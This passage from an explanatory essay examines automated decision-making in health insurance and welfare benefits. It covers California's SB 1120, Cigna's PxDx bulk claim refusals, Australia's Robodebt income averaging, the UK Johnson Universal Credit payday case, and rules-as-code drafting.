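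SB 1120 has a counterpart to "unknown". A plan that can't decide in time because information is missing must tell the doctor and the patient in writing what it still needs and when to expect a decision. It may request only reasonably necessary information. Three-valued evaluation also helps the insurer stay within that limit, because it shows that the insurer has no reason to ask E's clinic about improvement.

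C's false entry still gets through, because it isn't a blank.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

An insurer can go further and take refusals away from the program altogether. In one-sided automation, the software approves clear cases and sends all others to a person. An ordinary type is enough to enforce this:

```
decide : Request -> Approve or SendToPerson
```

The function's possible results do not include "refuse", so no mistake inside it can produce a refusal. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, permits roughly this arrangement. It lets algorithms "process and approve" requests but bars them from refusing care as medically unnecessary without human review.

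Stanford researchers Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that automating approval of clearly allowable requests would shorten delays and leave reviewers more time for complicated ones. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary of their research, *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

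If software could recognise all of those approvals, reviewers would have to read only about 70 of every 1,000 files. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the approved requests presumably needed judgment, but even half of it would be considerable.

Under this design, the only wrong decisions that no person reviews are approvals, such as the approval of C's scan. If the programmer types 60 instead of 6, patient A is no longer refused but waits for a person, who can approve the scan. If she types 0 instead of 6, the program approves anyone who has not improved, however short the treatment, without human review.

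That seems a good trade for an MRI scan, which costs money but rarely hurts anyone. It is a worse trade for spinal surgery, where a wrongful approval can injure the patient. An insurer could limit automatic approval to low-risk treatments and check a sample of approvals against attendance logs, which might catch C's clinic.

B still depends on the reviewer. Mello and colleagues warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop", a reviewer who is present but changes nothing. They worry in particular that an AI-written summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They would make insurers attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses all other cases without an AI-written summary or recommendation to refuse.

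Even without a summary, the reviewer knows that the software declined to approve each file she receives. The insurer could mix in some files that the software would have approved, so that she can't infer the software's decision from receiving a file.

One-sided automation can also cause delays. An insurer that employs too few reviewers leaves people like B waiting, which may have the same effect as refusing them. California gives the insurer five business days to decide after it receives the information it needs, or at most 72 hours in urgent cases. Software can report a missed deadline but can't prevent it.

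### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The main objection to all these designs is that people can sign a decision without exercising any judgment. The best evidence for this comes from an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which used internal Cigna records and interviews with former employees.

Cigna's system, PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), listed the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim paired an illness with a test or treatment not listed for it, the system marked the claim for refusal. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

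According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, it would have been 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them, but would not give details. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. This does distinguish them from prior authorization, but a patient who has to pay $350 for a blood test may skip the next one.

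PxDx was a lookup table, not modern AI. The Finding type would not have stopped its refusals, because a licensed doctor had electronically signed each one. The "records_opened" field would have been empty for 300,000 refusals, which would have been useful evidence if someone outside the company had seen it.

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds, so the problem was not a missing law. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's existing rules. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

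The signature gave so little protection because Cigna had a financial reason to avoid reviewing each file. Having a nurse and a doctor read a file before refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper. Signing refusals in bulk removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that this would turn down more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A genuine review of each file would probably have cost more than it saved.

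SB 1120 appears to forbid what the former employees described, since it covers reviews after treatment and requires considering each patient's circumstances. Washington's new law concerns prior authorization, so it would largely not cover a system like PxDx. KFF describes a similar federal case, in which the Labor Department took action against a large company that ran employers' plans and allegedly refused claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The company settled, and a fund compensated the patients.

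### Testing whether a review was real

Appeals can expose careless reviews, but few refusals are appealed. Mello and colleagues cite a study in which Medicare Advantage plans overturned nearly 82% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. Cigna, however, expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. The state senator who wrote SB 1120 cited an even lower appeal rate for 2021, fewer than 0.2% of some 49 million refused claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*.

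The reversal rate on appeal doesn't measure how often an insurer's refusals are wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 50 patients appeal, and 41 of them win, a reversal rate of 82%. The insurer could have been wrong in anywhere from 4.1% of the refusals, if the 950 that weren't appealed were all correct, to 99.1%, if they were all wrong.

An internal appeal may also repeat the mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test, and the case would have counted as a reversal only at that point.

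Time logs are better evidence, but they can only prove that no review took place. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a log that short rules out a review, but a file left open for ten minutes may still not have been read. Cigna already had this kind of data and used it to monitor output, sending its medical directors monthly scorecards that showed how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The same data could have exposed the practice, but the logs would protect patients only if a regulator collected them.

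A regulator can also monitor the number of refusals, even if no one appeals. RISE describes a Maryland law that requires insurers to report refusals every quarter and lets the insurance commissioner investigate a significant increase. A sudden rise after an insurer adds a test to a list like Cigna's might well show up in these reports.

To find out whether the refusals are right, independent doctors have to reread a sample, as the Inspector General's reviewers did. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, a random sample of only 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. Yang (2026), in *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*, proposes audit teams of nurses, data scientists, lawyers and patient advocates to examine sampled cases and data on how often staff override the software. Repeated reversals on appeal would trigger an audit automatically.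 Yang estimates that each team would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year, or about 40 cents per person covered, but nobody has tried the proposal yet.

Rereading a case tests whether the decision was right, but not whether the doctor reviewed the case before signing. If the list behind a system like PxDx is right 95% of the time, a doctor who signs everything unread will also be right 95% of the time. Override data have the same weakness, because a doctor who never overrules the software may be careless, or the software may be good.

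An auditor could plant test cases to find out whether a reviewing doctor reads the files or signs without reading them. The auditor would take old files in which the software had recommended refusal but independent doctors had agreed that the treatment was necessary, disguise them, and put 20 in the doctor's queue. A doctor who signs without reading would refuse all 20, while one who reads should catch most of the errors. The auditor would learn this without waiting for a patient to appeal.

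## Can a decision pass every check and still be unlawful?

Planted test cases can catch a doctor who signs without reading. But even a careful doctor, or a program that works perfectly, may be applying a rule that the law doesn't allow. This failure of validity has happened on a large scale in Australia and the United Kingdom, where benefits software did the calculations its designers intended, but courts found the results unlawful.

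### Robodebt's averages

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The system relied heavily on income averaging (*Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by the regulator APRA, 2024).

The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave their income for a whole year. So the system divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported.

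Suppose an invented student, Mia, has no job in the first half of the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In the second half she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $300 that a claimant earns in a fortnight. The calculation goes like this:

```
averaged income   = 26,000 / 26               = 1,000 per fortnight
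benefit due       = 500 - 0.5 * (1,000 - 300) =   150 per fortnight
supposed overpayment = (500 - 150) * 13       = 4,550
```

Mia owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. But a type checker would accept this program, even if it tracked units, since dollars per year divided by fortnights per year gives dollars per fortnight. A compliance check would recalculate the debt from the encoded rule, get $4,550 again, and report that the decision complied. The tax record is accurate, and the mistake is assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

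A programmer could have given averages and actual earnings different types, and required a payslip or bank record to create an actual-earnings value. The averaging code would then not have compiled. But the scheme's designers wanted to use averages, so they had no reason to define such a type.

Deanna Amato, who had received benefits while studying, brought the case that ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, explains that Centrelink, the benefits agency, averaged her income for 2011–12, claimed that she owed $2,754 and imposed a 10% penalty. It sent eight letters to an address she had left, and she learned of the debt only after Centrelink had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Once she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank what she had actually earned, and recalculated the overpayment as $1.48.

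In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes Justice Davies' finding that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal earnings.

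Because of the concession, the court never held a full hearing. But a royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reached the same view in 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted the day he received the report, in his remarks titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

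Better testing of the software would probably not have stopped this, because the legal problem was already known. Tribunals had rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. InDaily reports that Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to keep the lack of a legal basis hidden. The government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero only in 2020, after Amato's case.

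### Two paydays in one month

Robodebt's formula conflicted with the statute. In the British Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the program followed the regulations, but the result was still unlawful.

Universal Credit is a monthly benefit that falls as the claimant's wages rise. The program calculates it for each one-month "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Regulation 54 bases earnings on the amounts the claimant received in that period, and the program takes these from employers' reports to the tax authority. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before the benefit falls. At the time of the case, they lost 63p of benefit for each pound of wages above that amount.

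Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. If a month ended on a weekend or holiday, her wages came early and fell into the previous period. In 2018, for example, the period from 28 February to 30 March included both February's pay and March's, because Easter moved the March payday forward to the 29th. The next period included no pay at all.

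Her maximum award was £953.85, and the work allowance at the time was £192. The formula is:

```
award = 953.85 - 0.63 * max(0, wages - 192)
```

| Wages in the period | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|
| One payment, £472 | 0.63 × £280 = £176.40 | £777.45 |
| Two payments, £944 | 0.63 × £752 = £473.76 | £480.09 |
| None | £0 | £953.85 |

Over two ordinary months, she gets £1,554.90 in benefit. If one month has two paydays and the next has none, she gets £1,433.94, although her total wages are the same. The £120.96 difference is 63% of the £192 allowance, which she can't use in a month without wages. The court's calendar for 2018 shows four such months for someone paid at the end of the month, a loss of about £484, which is close to Johnson's own estimate of £500 a year.

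A claimant with no work allowance would lose nothing overall, as long as the double wages didn't wipe out the award, because the program deducts 63% of the two payments whether it does so at once or in two steps. This explains how a minister could tell Parliament after the ruling that many people with two payments would not lose money (Streetguide, *Parliamentary Debate*). Johnson and the three other women in the case did lose money because they all had an allowance.

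The swings themselves also caused harm. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant whose awards ranged from £55 to more than £900, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods was reluctant to accept a promotion because being paid the higher salary twice in one period would have left her with no benefit that month. She eventually took less skilled work with more convenient paydays.

### Why a faithful program lost

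A lower court had ruled that the program implemented regulation 54 incorrectly, because basing earnings "on" the amounts received allowed a payment to be counted in the month it was for. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the regulation also has to cover people who receive bonuses, or lump sums for several months' work, and its drafters wanted a computer to do the calculation without an official's judgment. The code therefore followed the text, and nobody disputed the wage data.

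The women won anyway, because Lady Justice Rose held that the refusal to make an exception for shifted paydays was irrational. English courts can strike down a government decision on that ground if no reasonable minister could have made it, which is a very demanding test. The government had argued that changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. She did not accept that there was no workable solution, since weekends and bank holidays are predictable and the program had already been changed many times for other reasons.

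The ruling does not endanger every cut-off. Rose gave the minimum age of 18 as an example of a line that may well be rational despite hard cases. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that this problem was common, predictable and seriously harmful, and that claimants could do nothing to avoid it. In October 2020 the government introduced regulations letting it move a wage payment to a different period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Past awards took longer to resolve. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and sent them back to be remade.

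A compliance check on each award would have found nothing wrong. But a check on the whole program could have found the problem by testing whether two people with the same job and family would receive the same total over a year if they claimed on different days. Running both through the 2018 calendar would have produced a counterexample. Woods knew of a real one in her sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th and who did not have the problem.

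The department came close to noticing the problem in January 2012, when a workshop slide estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year. But the court found no sign that anyone had told the minister about the same effect on wages.

### Three duties that a fixed rule can breach

When a statute gives an official a choice, public law in Britain and Australia generally forbids the official to give up that choice in advance. Officials may follow a policy, but they must be willing to depart from it for someone with a good reason. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion.

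The British Nationality Act program let the Secretary of State extend a time limit in special circumstances. If the Imperial College group had instead written a list of three acceptable circumstances, the program would have refused anyone with a fourth, and every refusal would have passed a compliance check. Even the group's careful version could lead to unlawful refusals if a department used it with an online form that had no way to ask for an extension.

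This rule protects choices that the legislation leaves open. Regulation 54 gave officials no choice about Johnson's wages, so they had no discretion to fetter. The court instead examined the minister's use of the power to make regulations.

Officials may also have a duty to consider a person's individual circumstances, as Medicare Advantage plans do. Amato's benefit depended on her earnings in particular fortnights. Centrelink had the power to find out those earnings but used it only after she went to court. A runtime gate could have blocked any debt without a payslip or bank record attached, but could not have ensured that anyone read the document correctly.

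People also need to learn of a decision and its reasons in time to challenge it. Amato had no such chance before she lost her refund. Victoria Legal Aid argued that her failure to answer letters could not show that she owed anything. The scheme treated a missing reply as grounds for a debt, much as Prolog treats a missing fact as false.

Diver cites a study by the Child Poverty Action Group, which found similar problems elsewhere in Universal Credit. The group concluded that the software departed from the legislation in places, and that its design kept staff from working around the results, for instance by accepting a claim early when fairness required it. The group is not neutral, since it campaigns for claimants and instructed the lawyers for three of the women in the Johnson case. However, it attributed these failings to design choices the government could have avoided, rather than to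 digital benefits as such.

### Which text prevails?

When the code and the statute differ, the statute ordinarily prevails, as it did for Amato. The lower court in Johnson's case held that the government must follow the regulations whatever it costs to change the computer, and the Court of Appeal accepted this as a principle. But its judges also considered the aim of automation when they interpreted regulation 54. Software can therefore influence how a law is interpreted even when the code has no legal force. That seems reasonable where the legislation was written for automation, but it would be a poor defence for a program like Robodebt.

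Governments already publish laws in forms that computers can process. The UK's public database, for example, tags the parts and sections of legislation, but the tags describe only the document's structure, and the English text is still the binding version. According to Diver, the Dutch tax authority goes further by writing tax rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute, and using them as the single source for its own systems. This gives the code authority inside the agency but does not make it law. Diver discusses the possibility of a legislature enacting code as law but gives no example of one that has.

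An app's formal legal status may matter less than it appears. Andrew Le Sueur, whom Diver quotes, argues that we should treat the app as the law, because it governs the relationship between citizen and state, and that it should come under democratic control. Robodebt supports his description, since for more than four years a formula without legal authority determined who received a demand for money.

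### Applied before anyone can object

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt leads COHUBICOL, the research programme for which Diver wrote. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) summarises her argument that the rule of law depends on written law being open to different readings, which people can contest, and that code can't reproduce this openness.

Diver distinguishes written rules from code by when they are interpreted. Someone who applies a written rule has to read it first, and can notice then that it makes no sense in the case at hand. With code, the programmer chooses one reading in advance, and the computer applies it immediately to everyone. A person can still object, but only after the program has acted. If the programmer's reading is out of date or the courts have since rejected it, the program goes on applying it until somebody changes the code.

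Diver concludes that encoded rules "should never be given legal effect". If a legislature did enact code and a court found a gap in it, the judge would write a judgment in English, and a programmer, probably one working for the government, would have to interpret that judgment to amend the code. The government would then ultimately decide how to interpret a ruling that was meant to bind it.

Both benefit cases support the point about timing. Centrelink took Amato's refund before she knew about the debt, and the women in the Johnson case sued over benefit reductions in 2018 but the Court of Appeal did not rule until June 2020. The cases are weaker evidence that code itself caused the problem. Underhill noted that paper systems may also need rigid rules, and a clerk with a calculator could have averaged Amato's income. Automation probably mattered mainly because it let a government apply a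 bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without examining their cases.

In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie argue that legal uncertainty is itself unjust, because it favours people who can afford good lawyers. They expect computers to remove most of it. Markou, who criticises the book, agrees that the present system is slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that encoding the law moves discretion to whoever chooses the data, the thresholds and the exceptions. Robodebt fits his account well, since the crucial decision was to use annual tax data instead of fortnightly earnings.

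### Encoding as a drafting aid

Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter active in the rules-as-code movement, has a more modest aim. In the passages that Diver quotes, he describes rules as code as a way for computers to help people handle legislation, not to automate legal decisions. Drafters would mark up the logic of a law as they wrote it. Anyone could trace a conclusion back to the text, and could correct or appeal it as if a person had followed the same logic. Waddington also distinguishes what an Act says, which a program can help with, from what it means for someone's rights, which may depend on court decisions that are not in the Act.

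There is some evidence that this works. The Imperial College group encoded the rules on abandoned babies and found a gap, and Catala's designers found an error in a French benefits simulator. In New Zealand, the Better Rules project put policy staff, drafters and programmers on the same team. It concluded that such teams could put policy into effect faster and test early drafts with the people affected. But this was the project's own assessment, and one of its experiments covered only part of one piece of legislation.

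A drafting aid could have helped in the Johnson case. If officials had run a draft of regulation 54 through one year's calendar for a worker paid on the last day of the month, they would have seen that some monthly assessment periods contained two paydays and others none. In 2012 the minister had suggested that people with monthly wages could choose assessment periods to match their paydays, but officials dropped the idea after further work. A test on a real calendar might have shown them what that decision would cost claimants.

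Robodebt is a harder case for Waddington's approach. A programmer who placed each formula beside its section of the Act would have found no section that authorised averaging, but that would have helped only if the people in charge had been willing to correct the flaw.

Encoding rules while drafting them could also change what legislators enact. Diver worries that they will neglect policies that are hard to express in code. Denmark already encourages simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can automate more decisions, and the Better Rules team reported that legislation is difficult to encode unless its authors planned for it. Regulation 54 reflects the same pressure, since its drafters avoided asking which month a payment was for. Legislators could use Waddington's method to see who would lose from such a simplification, but they would still have to decide whether the loss was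 acceptable.

Universal Credit may provide a test of the method. In 2022 the department hired Novallex, a New Zealand firm, to produce a rules-as-code version of the benefit. Johnson's paydays in 2018 would make a good first test case.
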